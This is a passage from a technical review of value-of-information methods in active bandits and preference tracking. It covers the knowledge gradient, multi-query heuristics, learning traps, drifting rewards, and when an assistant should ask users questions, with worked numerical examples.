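Two papers from October 2026 replace the one-step value in other ways. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to pick the best k items from a large pool using thumbs-up ratings and pairwise comparisons. They began with the knowledge gradient but objected that it gives no value to an evaluation that cannot change the current top k. Their method scores an evaluation by how much it reduces uncertainty about items near the cutoff, weighted by how serious a mistake about each item would be. It holds the current estimates fixed, so an evaluation can have value without changing the selection. Near the end of the budget, the method switches to the knowledge gradient because few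 later evaluations remain to prepare for.

A simple version of this score uses the known arm's 0.5 as the cutoff. The expected loss from wrongly rejecting the unknown arm is then 0.198 per round. Narrowing the belief by one query, with the estimate held at 0, reduces that loss to 0.191, so the first query scores about 0.007, or 20 times its knowledge gradient. The score is good at flagging an uncertain arm, but it doesn't measure a gain in reward, so an agent can't compare it with a fee. With 400 rounds left, the score would favor a query because 400 × 0.007 exceeds the cost of 2.5, even though no fixed block of queries is worth its cost at that horizon. Goldberger and Rudi avoid this problem because their budget is fixed and their method only allocates it.

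Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, plans several observations per arm and proves how far the result can fall short. The agent has a fixed number of plays, sees every reward, and then chooses one arm. Rewards earned during the test phase do not count. Guha's algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Set a price for each play and a price for selecting an arm.
2. For each arm separately, work out a plan that specifies when to keep playing, when to select the arm and when to give up on it.
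3. Rank the arms by expected reward relative to how much of the play budget and of the single final selection their plans are likely to use.
4. Carry out the plans in that order, moving on whenever a plan gives up on its arm.

The planning in step 2 resembles the blinkered policy, since it considers many future observations of one arm at a time. An arm whose first few plays reveal little can still be scheduled if the full series is valuable enough. Guha proves that the algorithm always achieves at least 43% of the best possible expected reward, compared with a third for an earlier method. For rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee for a related algorithm approaches 63% when the achievable reward is not too small relative to the number of plays. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical results may be much better. They do not carry over directly to an agent that pays for each query, because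 the model has a fixed budget instead of a fee.

### What the knowledge gradient gets wrong in ordinary bandits

Edwards and colleagues compared the knowledge gradient with policies based on the Gittins index, which scores each arm by combining its estimated reward with the value of learning more about it. Always choosing the arm with the highest Gittins index is optimal in an ordinary bandit with independent arms, an infinite horizon and discounted rewards.

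With normal rewards, the knowledge gradient never chooses a dominated arm (one with a lower estimate that the agent already knows more about), but it still misjudges how much there is to learn. When one arm is new and the other has two or more observations' worth of information, the knowledge gradient of the better-known arm is often close to zero, so the policy hardly distinguishes between an arm the agent knows fairly well and one it knows very well. The policy explores too much in some states and too little in others.

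This can make an agent inconsistent. It may pull an arm, see a reward good enough to raise the arm's Gittins index, and then switch to another arm, whereas an optimal agent would have stayed.

The loss depends on how noisy the rewards are. In simulations with ten arms, Edwards and colleagues found that the knowledge gradient did well when the noise was low, because a single observation provided most of the available information. It was weakest at moderate noise, with a noise variance between about 1 and 10 times that of the initial belief, depending on the number of arms. With very noisy rewards, learning took so long that pulling the arm with the best estimate was effective.

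The example with a noise variance of 25 fits this pattern. Even if queries were free, a fixed block would need about 110 rounds to recover the reward given up on test pulls. Edwards and colleagues used discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, which correspond to horizons of roughly 10 and 100 rounds. An S-curve therefore does little harm when the horizon is too short for any series of observations to be worthwhile, and the most harm when a series would be worthwhile but a single observation would not.

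Edwards and colleagues propose three repairs:

- **Non-dominated KG** applies the usual rule but excludes dominated arms.
- **Positive KG** changes the score of the leading arm. The ordinary rule gives that arm credit only for results that would drop it below the runner-up. The modified rule uses a rise of the same size instead.
- **The KG index** scores each arm separately against an imaginary arm with a known reward. The score is the known reward at which one trial, followed by a final decision, would just break even.

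The first two repairs clearly improved on the original when rewards followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. The KG index did best there, only slightly ahead of positive KG. With normally distributed rewards, the KG index was strong at a discount factor of 0.9 and weaker at 0.99. Over a fixed horizon without discounting, the original rule was preferable from about 60 rounds on.

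None of the repairs accounts for observations beyond the next one. Edwards and colleagues note that, with yes-or-no rewards, short-sighted errors become more important as the discount factor rises, and that excluding dominated arms does not correct them. The KG index has the same limitation. For an untried yes-or-no arm with every success rate equally likely, the index is 0.666 with 1,000 rounds left and never exceeds 2/3, the estimate after one success, however many rounds remain. An agent using the index would therefore never try that arm if a known arm had a mean reward of 0.7.

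Edwards and colleagues also tested arms with linked rewards, where observing one arm gives information about others. In a 2012 paper, Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier had presented the knowledge gradient's ability to account for such links as a major advantage. In the new test, the version that used the links both to update its beliefs and to choose an arm did clearly worse than one that used them only to update its beliefs. Edwards and colleagues could not say exactly why, and the test covered only ten arms.

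### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues wanted active-bandit algorithms that account for more than one query, but they knew of no efficient way to calculate the multi-query knowledge gradient for arms with yes-or-no rewards. For their tests, they approximated the beliefs and rewards as normally distributed and used a non-greedy version that valued several queries together.

Their own proposal, the mind-changing cost heuristic, skips the calculation of v(m). It estimates how many queries in a row would be needed to bring a trailing arm level with the leader, and it compares the cost of that many queries with what the agent stands to lose by committing now. The agent queries if

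c × m̂ < α × R̂

where R̂ is the expected regret from taking the current leader for all remaining rounds and α is a setting that controls how readily the agent queries. The estimated number of queries is

m̂ = max{1, 2 × min[(Tᵢ + 1)Δ̂ᵢ]²}, rounded up

Here Tᵢ is the number of times the agent has queried arm i, Δ̂ᵢ is the arm's estimated shortfall from the leader, and the minimum is over the trailing arms. The product (Tᵢ + 1)Δ̂ᵢ is roughly the number of extra successes the arm needs to catch up. It is squared because a running total of random results typically needs four times as many steps to drift twice as far.

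For example, suppose an agent with 10,000 rounds has queried each of two arms 18 times and seen 11 successes on one and 9 on the other. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.5. The trailing arm needs 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 extra successes, so m̂ is 2 × 1.9² = 7.2, which rounds up to 8. With normal approximations to the two beliefs, committing to the leader has an expected regret of 0.0236 per round, or about 235 units over the remaining 9,964 rounds. With α = 1, the agent queries at a fee of 2, because eight queries cost 16 units, but stops at a fee of 50, because they cost 400. With α = 2, it would query at either fee.

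The expected regret R̂ is the value of perfect information over the remaining rounds, so the heuristic compares the cost of a limited number of queries, m̂, with the maximum value that any number of queries could have. This avoids the one-step rule's error of assigning zero value to useful queries. It also overstates the benefit, because the m̂ queries might make the arms' estimates equal without revealing which arm is better, and α has to correct for this.

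The formula for m̂ has no noise term and suits rewards between 0 and 1. Applied unchanged to the earlier example with noise of 5, it gives m̂ = 1. With α = 1, the agent would then start querying with only 11 rounds left.

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on yes-or-no arms over 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with three rivals:

- The non-greedy knowledge gradient.
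- A schedule that queries with probability 1/t in round t.
- A version of DMED, a standard bandit algorithm, that stops querying once the algorithm has narrowed its choice to a single arm.

All the methods used DMED to choose arms, so they differed in when they queried. The 1/t schedule and the DMED stopping rule sometimes did poorly, which Krueger and colleagues attribute to both rules ignoring the query cost. The mind-changing heuristic never quite beat the best competing method, but its performance held up better across the two query costs.

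A separate test used six arms, one with a success rate of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4, at a query cost of 2. An agent that picked an arm at random and kept it would lose an average of 0.233 per round, or about 2,300 units over the horizon, which equals the cost of nearly 1,200 queries. Krueger and colleagues compared the heuristic at various values of α with DMED stopped at various preset times. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret and was much less sensitive to α than DMED was to its stopping time. A good preset stopping time depends on how far apart the arms' success rates are, which is unknown in advance, while the heuristic adjusts as its estimates of those differences change.

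## Two rewards that matter only when both are known

If a single query reveals a reward exactly, a block of repeated queries to that reward is worth no more than one. But that one query can be worthless on its own, because the choice also depends on another reward that the agent has not seen.

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes in each of 1,000 episodes, or complete runs from start to finish. Route B gives a known total reward of 1.6. Route A has two steps, each of which has a reward of either 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. These rewards stay the same in every episode. Each query subtracts 5 from the agent's total reward. The figures for the route examples are original calculations, not results from the papers.

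Route A's estimated total is 1, so the agent initially prefers route B, whose total is 1.6. Querying one step moves the estimate for route A to either 1.5 or 0.5. Both are below 1.6, so the query's one-step value is 0. Its net gain under the one-step rule is −5.6, which is the fee of 5 plus the 0.6 given up by taking route A for the test. An agent that follows the rule takes route B in all 1,000 episodes.

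With probability 1/4, however, both steps have a reward of 1 and route A is better by 0.4. Knowing both rewards is therefore worth 0.1 per episode. The best plan is to take route A in the first episode and query the first step. If its reward is 0, the agent returns to route B permanently; otherwise it queries the second step as well. This plan makes 1.5 queries on average, which cost 7.5 units, and taking route A in the first episode costs another 0.6. Over the remaining 999 episodes the agent gains 99.9 units on average, for a net gain of 91.8. Querying both steps regardless of the first result would net 89.3.

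The one-step rule works well once the first step is known to give a reward of 1. The estimate for route A is then 1.5, and a second query raises it to 2 half the time, so that query is worth 0.2 per episode, or about 200 units. But an agent following the rule would refuse the first query even at a fee of zero, because the test run loses 0.6, although the two-step plan is worthwhile at any fee below about 66.

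The rule can also make the agent commit to route A too readily. If route B yields 0.4, route A looks better at the start, and no single query can bring route A's estimate below 0.5. The agent therefore takes route A without querying, although both of its steps yield 0 a quarter of the time. Querying both steps would again be worth 0.1 per episode. A single query has a positive one-step value only if route B yields between 0.5 and 1.5.

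### Valuing the pair

KG(\*) compares blocks of different sizes, but every observation in a block is of the same quantity. A block of any size has a value of 0 for either step of route A, so the best average value per observation is also 0.

Planning any number of queries about one step fails for the same reason. The blinkered policy avoids this problem only if it can consider queries about both steps together. Hay and colleagues group queries by the action whose value they affect, so both steps of route A fall in one group, and the policy would find the best plan. But their definition requires each query to affect the value of only one action. In larger problems, many routes share steps, so no such grouping exists.

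*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives a short proof that observations can be worth more together than separately. An agent must label an item as positive or negative, each equally likely, or leave it unlabeled. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and no label earns 0. Two independent tests are each right with probability 3/4. After one test, labeling the item earns 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0 on average, no better than leaving it unlabeled. After two tests, the agent labels the item only if the tests agree. Both are right with probability 9/16 and both are wrong with probability 1/16, so the pair is worth 9/16 − 3 × 1/16 = 0.375.

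Both tests concern the same label, so a rule that valued a block of two would find this gain. The example also shows that the value of information is not submodular in general, which means that observations do not always have diminishing returns. When a value is submodular, picking the most valuable observation at each step is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value for a fixed number of observations. That guarantee does not apply to the value of information in general.

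Valuing sets of different observations avoids the error, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional observation. Bilgic and Getoor (2014), in *Value of Information Lattice*, reduce the number for problems such as medical diagnosis, where each test has a price and a wrong diagnosis carries a penalty. Their method discards any set containing a test that adds no information about the diagnosis once the other results in the set are known. For a thyroid data set with 20 tests, this leaves 28,806 of more than a million sets.

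Their look-ahead policy finds the set of tests with the highest value net of cost, buys one test from it and then recalculates. On route A, the pair has a positive net value, so the agent would follow the best plan, querying one step and then the other only if the first result is a 1. As in Tolpin and Shimony's method, the valuation leaves out the option to stop early, so the agent would wrongly reject the pair at fees between about 50 and 66.

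Bilgic and Getoor tested the look-ahead policy on five medical data sets, and it never did worse than any of the alternatives. The greedy policy, which values one test at a time, often stopped too early and sometimes did worse than buying every relevant test regardless of price. It failed partly because of prices rather than information, since the first blood test in a group also includes the cost of drawing blood, which can exceed the value of any single result.

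Another approach gives credit for progress toward a decision, even if the decision does not change yet. *Bayesian Active Edge Evaluation on Expensive Graphs* (2017) describes one such algorithm, EC², from Golovin and colleagues. EC² links every pair of possibilities that call for different decisions and weights each link by the product of the two possibilities' probabilities. An observation cuts a link if it rules out either possibility, and the algorithm chooses the observation that cuts the most weight on average.

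Route A has four equally likely combinations of rewards, and taking it is best only when both rewards are 1. A link of weight 1/16 joins that combination to each of the other three. Querying the first step's reward cuts all three links if the reward is 0 and two of them if it is 1. The query therefore removes five-sixths of the total weight on average, even though its one-step value is 0.

*Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) notes that EC² is near-optimal for settling a decision at the lowest cost when each possibility has a single best decision. But EC²'s score, like Goldberger and Rudi's, cannot be compared with a fee. If route B paid 1.99 instead of 1.6, the links and their weights would not change, but knowing both rewards would be worth only 2.5 units over the remaining episodes, half the cost of one query.

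### Greedy and omniscient estimates

For problems with many states, Krueger and colleagues propose two ways to estimate the value of knowing one reward. Both compare an informed agent with an ignorant one:

- **Greedy VOI** compares the current agent with the same agent after it has learned that reward. (VOI stands for value of information.)
- **Omniscient VOI** compares an agent that knows every other reward with one that knows them all.

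Both assume perfect knowledge of the reward being queried, so they avoid the problem that a single noisy observation may be too weak to change the choice. Greedy VOI still ignores later queries about other rewards. Greedy VOI is 0 for each step of route A, for the reason already given.

Omniscient VOI does detect the connection. Half the time, the other step's reward is 1. In those cases, an agent that knows this but not the first step's reward estimates route A at 1.5 and takes route B. A fully informed agent switches to route A half the time and gains 0.4 each time it does. Each step's estimate is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Because each estimate counts the whole joint gain, the two add up to 0.2, although knowing both rewards is worth only 0.1.

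When either reward could make the other unnecessary, one-step rules err in the opposite direction. Suppose routes C and D each have one step that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the known route still pays 1.6.

| Unknown rewards | Greedy VOI, each | Omniscient VOI, each | Value of knowing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps of route A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Routes C and D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

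For routes C and D, the sum of the greedy estimates is too high and the sum of the omniscient estimates is too low. Omniscient VOI shrinks further as alternatives are added. With ten such routes, it is only 0.0004 per episode for each route, because at least one of the other nine almost always gives a reward of 2. Yet querying any one of the ten would gain about 194 units.

Krueger and colleagues convert either estimate into a maximum number of queries per reward:

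N = k × E × VOI / c

Here E is the number of episodes left and k controls how readily the agent queries. With k = 1, omniscient VOI gives 1,000 × 0.1 / 5 = 20 queries for each step of route A, although one query reveals the reward exactly. Making all 40 queries would cost 200 units, twice what perfect information is worth. The formula gives 0.08 queries for each of the ten alternative routes.

With k = 1, the formula has the same form as Hay and colleagues' upper bound on the average number of queries. It gives an upper limit, not the number of queries that would maximize the agent's net gain.

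In practice, the agent recalculates the estimates every episode, so the excess would disappear in this example. After querying each step once, the agent would know both rewards exactly, and the estimated value of querying them again would fall to zero. It would waste a query only when it queried the second step after the first had shown a 0, which would waste 2.5 units on average. With noisy rewards, the estimates fall more gradually and the excess can be larger.

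A different method, Simulated Query Rollout, evaluates a whole query strategy at once. The agent draws possible environments from its current beliefs, simulates all its episodes in each and averages the results. Krueger and colleagues use this to choose a single number of queries for every action in every state. A faster version assumes that the agent learns the queried rewards immediately, without visiting them. For route A, that version would value one query per step at about 1,000 × 0.1 − 10 = 90 units and two per step at 80, so it would choose one. The first query's value then includes what the second makes possible. However, the agent also queries rewards that don't affect its choices, which adds to its query costs.

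### Forks and unavoidable states

Schulze and Evans illustrate the difference with two small problems in which the agent has only one choice, at the fork. In Late Fork, the agent takes a series of forced steps and then chooses between two final actions. Every policy includes the forced steps, so the agent should query only at the fork. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and determines which series of steps follows. Every reward counts toward the value of one branch or the other, so the agent should query everywhere. Schulze and Evans's tree-search algorithm beat simpler query rules on both problems over 30 episodes but not over 50.

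Route A resembles one branch of an Early Fork. Greedy VOI is 0 for its steps and for the forced steps of a Late Fork, but this is correct only for the forced steps. An agent therefore cannot tell from a one-step value of 0 whether a reward is irrelevant or is part of a useful combination. It can tell from omniscient VOI, which is 0 for the forced steps and 0.1 for each step of route A.

An agent sees where its actions lead even when it doesn't query the reward, so it can find out which states are unavoidable before making any queries. Krueger and colleagues note that the best policy is therefore sometimes to learn the layout first and query rewards afterward.

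They compared their methods on three problems in which the agent knew the layout:

- **Chain:** a line of ten states with a reward only at the far end.
- **Long-Y:** a problem of length ten that resembles Late Fork. Only the two final states are worth querying.
- **Grid:** a four-by-four grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, with a query cost of 1 or 10. The agent's initial belief about each average reward was a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The baselines allowed 25 queries for each action in each state, or the same total without a limit on any one action. Krueger and colleagues had tuned this number by hand in earlier experiments, which an agent facing a new problem could not do.

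The VOI methods did better on long-Y because they did not query the unavoidable states. The faster version of Simulated Query Rollout did better on the chain and the grid, where the VOI methods earned more reward but lost more than that advantage to query costs. Krueger and colleagues used k = 1 throughout and suggest that a smaller value might have helped. Never querying did remarkably well on the chain with the higher query cost, which they attribute to the difficulty of the task and to initial beliefs that were too optimistic about the rewards.

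The VOI methods queried too much overall but relatively little in the early episodes, when information is most useful. To save computation, Krueger and colleagues estimated each value from a single environment drawn from the agent's beliefs. Even if a reward is worth knowing on average, knowing it makes no difference in most individual environments.

On Route A, for example, both steps pay 1 in a random draw with probability 1/4, and omniscient VOI is then 0.4. In the other three-quarters of draws it is 0. The average is the correct 0.1, but an agent that relies on one draw per episode has a three-in-four chance of delaying its first query to a later episode. Krueger and colleagues suggest using more draws, or a rule based on confidence bounds, to encourage earlier querying. They caution that the experiments are not a rigorous evaluation of the methods.

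### A known option that changes which query is best

Rewards can also interact when they belong to separate actions. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent makes one final choice among three options. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Option 3 has a known value. The agent can observe the exact value of option 1 or option 2, and each observation subtracts 0.2 from its payoff.

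Suppose option 3 is worth 0.6. Solving the example gives these net gains over choosing option 2 immediately, which is worth 1 on average:

| First observation | Net gain if the agent must then choose | Net gain if it may observe again |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Option 2 | −0.025 | 0.10 |

The one-step rule favors observing option 1 and treats observing option 2 as a loss. But if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25, the agent's fallback is option 3 at 0.6, and observing option 1 then yields a net gain of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.25. This happens half the time, so it adds 0.125 to the value of observing option 2 first. If the agent observes option 1 first, no second observation is worth making.

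If option 3 is worth less than 0.4, it is better to observe option 1 first. If option 3 is worth between 0.4 and 1.35, it is better to observe option 2 first. Once option 3 reaches 1.35, the best choice is to take it without observing anything. The one-step rule does not switch to option 2 until option 3 is worth 0.75, so the agent makes the wrong first observation when option 3 is worth between 0.4 and 0.75.

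The blinkered policy fails in the same way. Each option needs only one observation, so planning more observations of the same option adds nothing to the one-step value.

Krueger and colleagues also use the example to show that no index rule can be optimal for active bandits. An index rule, such as one based on the Gittins index, scores each option without regard to the others, so changing the value of option 3 could never reverse the order of options 1 and 2.

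### Learning traps

In the route example, an agent following the one-step rule never makes a query. When observations are free and the agent only has to choose among sources, the rule can instead keep it on an inferior source permanently. Liang and Mu (2020), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, study this with a series of agents who all want to estimate the same quantity, ω. Each agent makes one observation, from whichever source most reduces uncertainty about ω immediately, and publishes the result. The agents represent researchers who choose studies for their immediate results rather than for what those studies make possible later.

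In their main example there are three sources, each with independent noise of variance 1:

- Source 1 measures 3ω + b, where b is an unknown but constant bias.
- Source 2 measures b alone.
- Source 3 measures ω alone.

One observation of source 3 adds 1 to the precision (the inverse of variance) of the estimate of ω. One observation of source 1 adds 9/(v + 1), where v is the variance of the current belief about b. Source 2 adds nothing at first, because b alone gives no information about ω. Source 3 is therefore the best immediate choice if v is above 8. Observing it gives no information about b, so v stays the same and every later agent also chooses source 3.

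Liang and Mu call this a learning trap. Subtracting an observation of source 2 from an observation of source 1 gives 3ω with a noise variance of 2. The pair therefore adds at least 4.5 to the precision, while two observations of source 3 add only 2. In the long run, alternating between sources 1 and 2 increases precision 2.25 times as fast as using source 3 alone. A single observation of source 2 would end the trap, because it would bring v below 1, whatever its previous value, and source 1 would then add more than 4.5. But no agent makes that observation, because its immediate value is zero.

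The trap exists only because source 3 is available. Without it, the agents would have to learn about b to learn about ω, and they would settle on the efficient mix of the other two sources. Adding an accurate source can therefore slow learning.

Liang and Mu generalize this with what they call complementary sets, which are groups of sources that together reveal ω, but only if none is left out. Suppose there are K unknown quantities, including ω and the biases. Under a technical condition on the sources, for any complementary set with fewer than K sources, there are starting beliefs that lead agents to use only that set forever. Such a set is a trap if a better one exists. When every complementary set has K sources, agents eventually learn efficiently even though they look only one step ahead.

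Their remedies match what works for route A. Letting each agent divide a large enough batch of observations among different sources eliminates the possible traps. In the three-source example, batches of two would lead the first agent to choose sources 1 and 2 together. The batch size needed depends on the details of the problem, and no size based only on the number of sources and unknowns is always sufficient. Replacing each observation with several from the same source eliminates none of the traps, though it can free agents who start with certain beliefs. A third remedy is to provide free, precise information about the biases that affect the best set of sources, which Liang and Mu compare to public funding for basic and methodological research.

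A trap can slow learning by any factor. In a variant of the example, source 1 measures ω + b and source 3 measures only ω/L. The best pair increases precision L²/4 times as fast as source 3. With L = 10, agents in the trap learn 25 times more slowly than they could.

If ω never changes, even these agents eventually learn it, so their average loss per period shrinks toward zero. But the loss can persist if ω and the biases drift slowly. For the original three sources, Liang and Mu's result implies that the long-run average squared error in the trap can be about 1.5 times the error achievable with the best sources.

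## Rewards that drift, and queries that come too late or too early

In the fixed bandits of the earlier sections, an agent that wrongly turns down a query will never make it, because its belief stays the same while the horizon gets shorter. In the earlier example with noise of 5, the first query is worthwhile under the one-step rule only if at least 7,420 rounds remain. An agent that starts with 5,000 rounds declines, and a thousand rounds later it is even further from the threshold.

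A query comes late only if something changes while the agent waits. The fee might fall, or the agent might learn something useful without querying. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some queries came late because the agent estimated their value from a new random draw each episode. The rewards may also drift, in which case the agent's uncertainty grows until it queries.

### Tracking what people want

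People's preferences do drift. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks for *HorizonBench*. Each time, participants described an event they had planned, chose six preferences they thought it might affect, and rated them. For 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale two weeks later. Because participants chose the preferences this way, the figure doesn't apply to preferences in general.

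Li and colleagues also tested 25 language models on simulated users whose preferences had changed, and all 25 leaned toward the outdated preference. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points, so the answer to a direct question could have been quite valuable.

Drift also changes how long an agent should keep querying. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* that an agent learning a fixed average reward eventually stops measuring because its estimate becomes accurate. An agent tracking a changing state may have to keep measuring forever, even if it knows exactly how the state tends to change.

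Davies (2024), in *Learning about a changing state*, works out when such an agent should start. The changing quantity can stand for what a service's users currently want. Each period, the service can buy information before it picks a setting. It then loses the squared distance between that setting and what users want, and their wishes take a random step with variance σ². Here c is the price per unit of precision instead of per query, so a query that costs 4 and has a noise variance of 25 gives c = 100.

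The expected loss in a period equals the variance of the service's belief, v. A small amount of extra precision lowers v at a rate of v², so a myopic agent, which counts only the current period, buys when v² exceeds c. It waits until its variance passes √c and then buys just enough each period to hold it there. A forward-looking agent does the same at a lower variance, V, which solves

1/c = 1/V² − δ/(V + σ²)²

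where δ is the discount factor, the weight on next period's costs relative to this period's.

Suppose c = 100, σ² = 1 and δ = 0.9, and the service knows exactly what users want in period 0. Without any purchases, the variance in period t is t. The table shows the results of Davies's formulas for these numbers alongside those of the one-step rule. These figures, and those in the other examples below, are original calculations.

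| Rule | Variance threshold | First purchase | Long-run loss per period | Long-run spending per period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the current period | 10 | Period 11 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 10.91 |
| Forward-looking | 5.86 | Period 6 | 5.86 | 2.49 | 8.35 |
| One-step rule | 3.16 | Period 4 | 3.16 | 7.60 | 10.76 |

The myopic agent starts five periods late and from then on acquires too little information. The returns to information diminish from the first unit. At a variance of 11, the first 0.01 units of precision lower the variance by 1.09 and the next 0.01 lower it by 0.89. Because there is no S-curve, considering larger blocks of information, as KG(\*) does, would not help.

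The myopic agent errs by ignoring that information bought today reduces how much it needs to buy tomorrow. At a variance of 5.86, about 73% of each unit of precision survives a period of drift. That saves 73 units of spending in the next period, worth 66 today, so the net cost of a unit of precision is about 34.3 instead of 100. The square root of 34.3 is 5.86, the threshold in the table. Davies describes the benefit as being able to "share the load" with one's past selves when staying up to date.

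An agent following the one-step rule makes the opposite mistake and buys too early and too much. It assumes that it will never buy again, so it credits today's purchase with a lower loss in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, this multiplies the estimated benefit by 10. But the agent will buy again next period, so today's purchase mainly reduces what it spends then. Its total cost ends up almost the same as the myopic agent's.

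In a fixed bandit, the best plan is to query for a while and then stop for good, whereas in Davies's model the agent waits for a while and never stops querying once it starts.

### Drift that has limits

That result depends on wishes being able to drift without limit. Davies also considers a quantity that tends to return to its usual level, so uncertainty about it stops growing. In that case, the myopic agent either queries from the start or never queries.

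When uncertainty levels off below the myopic threshold, the myopic agent never buys information, rather than buying it late. For example, suppose the variance without any information is always 9, and 90% of any reduction carries over to the next period. With c still at 100, the myopic agent never buys, because 9 is below its threshold of 10, and its discounted losses total 90. An agent that buys enough information to bring the variance down to 5.4 and hold it there has discounted losses and spending that total about 72.

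Davies's third case is a steady trend with an unknown starting point and slope. If the periods are evenly spaced, the myopic agent always starts buying eventually. It may later stop, because it also learns about the trend from every purchase.

*PEARL* (2026) argues that people's preferences change rapidly during certain periods, such as a shift in life circumstances, and then settle, rather than drifting endlessly. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users changed over three epochs and then stayed fixed. Exploring during the change improved later results, and by the tenth epoch it led a greedy method by 3.6 points.

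The myopic error is worse when rewards stop drifting. If the drift in the main example stops after eight periods, the variance stays at 8 and the myopic agent never buys. A single purchase that lowers the variance to 3.16 would cost 19 and save 48 in discounted losses. The one-step rule gets this purchase exactly right, because no further purchase is needed once the drift stops.

### How often to ask

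In Davies's model, the agent can buy tiny amounts of information with no fixed cost, so it buys in every period. But asking a person usually has a fixed cost, however small the question. Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, studies an agent that tracks a state with two possible values. Each update has a fixed cost plus one that depends on how much the agent learns. Between updates, the agent's belief drifts back toward the long-run average because the state may have changed.

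The agent has to decide what to learn and when. Barilla treats the timing as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent updates only when the value of updating now exceeds the value of carrying on and updating at the best later time by the full fixed fee. Barilla proves that the agent eventually either stops learning or settles into updating at fixed intervals, with each update leading to one of the same two beliefs.

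A faster-changing state gives the agent more to learn, but each answer also goes out of date sooner, so more volatility does not always call for more frequent updates. Barilla shows that, in problems where the two states are symmetric, the interval between updates shrinks as volatility rises from near zero, then grows again as volatility approaches a level beyond which the agent stops updating.

In a simplified example, an assistant chooses between two styles in each round. It earns 1 if it uses the style its user currently prefers and 0 otherwise, and the user's preference sometimes switches between rounds. The assistant can ask for the preference before choosing, which reduces its reward by 2. Without asking, it earns 0.5 per round on average, and the table shows the long-run gain over that average.

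| Chance of a switch per round | Best interval between questions | Gain per round | Interval under the one-step rule | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66 rounds | 0.439 | 5 rounds | 0.098 |
| 1% | 23 | 0.317 | 5 | 0.080 |
| 5% | 13 | 0.133 | 5 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 13 | 0.028 | 8 | 0.010 |
| 12% | 18 | 0.004 | 12 | Under 0.001 |
| 12.5% or more | Never | 0 | Never | 0 |

An assistant that counted only the current round would never ask, since an answer can add at most 0.5 to that round's reward. Under the one-step rule, the assistant asks far too often. If the chance of a switch is 1% and the assistant asked five rounds ago, its information has only about a 5% chance of being wrong. The rule still values a new answer at 2.4, because it compares asking now with never asking again. The gain from each question barely covers the fee, and the assistant would do much better by waiting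 until it had more to learn.

An agent that never learns may still be acting optimally. In some of Barilla's cases, an agent that starts out well informed keeps updating forever, while one that starts out too uncertain never updates, because keeping a fairly accurate belief up to date is worthwhile but building one from nothing is not. Barilla calls these cases learning traps, although the agent in them plans ahead perfectly. The agents in Liang and Mu's traps get stuck because they look only one step ahead. Barilla adds that such traps may still be bad for society, for instance if other people would benefit from what the agent learned.

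Barilla also finds that an update can be worthwhile even if it can't change the agent's current action, because it may change when the agent switches later. This happens only before the regular cycle begins. Within the cycle, every update has some chance of changing the action.

### The value of waiting

The one-step rule can also make an agent query too early when nothing drifts, if the agent could ask later on better terms. Suppose some information is worth 0.5 to a choice the agent will make next week. Asking for it today subtracts 0.3 from that value, while asking just before the choice subtracts only 0.1. Compared with never asking, asking today gains 0.2, so an agent that considers only "now" and "never" asks today, even though waiting would gain 0.4.

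This error can't arise in a fixed bandit with a constant fee. The agent uses the information in every round, so any delay wastes some of it, and a query that is worthwhile at all should be made immediately. Outside that setting, a positive one-step value shows only that the agent should query at some point.

Waiting is also risky because the chance to ask may disappear. In the example, waiting is better unless there is more than a 50% chance that nobody will be available to answer next week.

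Waiting can be better even if the fee never falls, because the agent may never need the answer. Suppose the fee is always 0.2, and there is a 60% chance that a task will come up in which the answer is worth 0.5. Asking in advance gains 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.10 on average. Asking only if the task comes up gains 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.18 on average. The difference of 0.08 comes from avoiding the fee in the 40% of cases where the task doesn't come up.

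An agent that waits must still count all the later uses of an answer. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a web assistant that doesn't know which airplane seat its user prefers. Asking carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An assistant that values the answer only for the current booking never asks, however many flights it books. Over four bookings the answer is worth 0.20, so asking once would have produced a net gain of 0.05.

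Wang and colleagues measured how often this matters, using simulated users with 20 tasks each. About a third of the preferences that were worth learning were of this kind: no single task justified the question, but repeated use did. They compared three ways of deciding when to ask:

- An assistant that valued only the current task learned 5% of these preferences.
- Their own method, which adds up the expected benefit over future tasks and subtracts the cost, learned 80%.
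- An oracle that knew the answers and the future tasks, and planned its questions to maximize the net benefit, learned only 45%.

The oracle never asked about any of these preferences before the first task that used it. Wang and colleagues programmed the oracle to wait when asking and waiting tied, so this shows that asking earlier was never necessary, but not that it was harmful.

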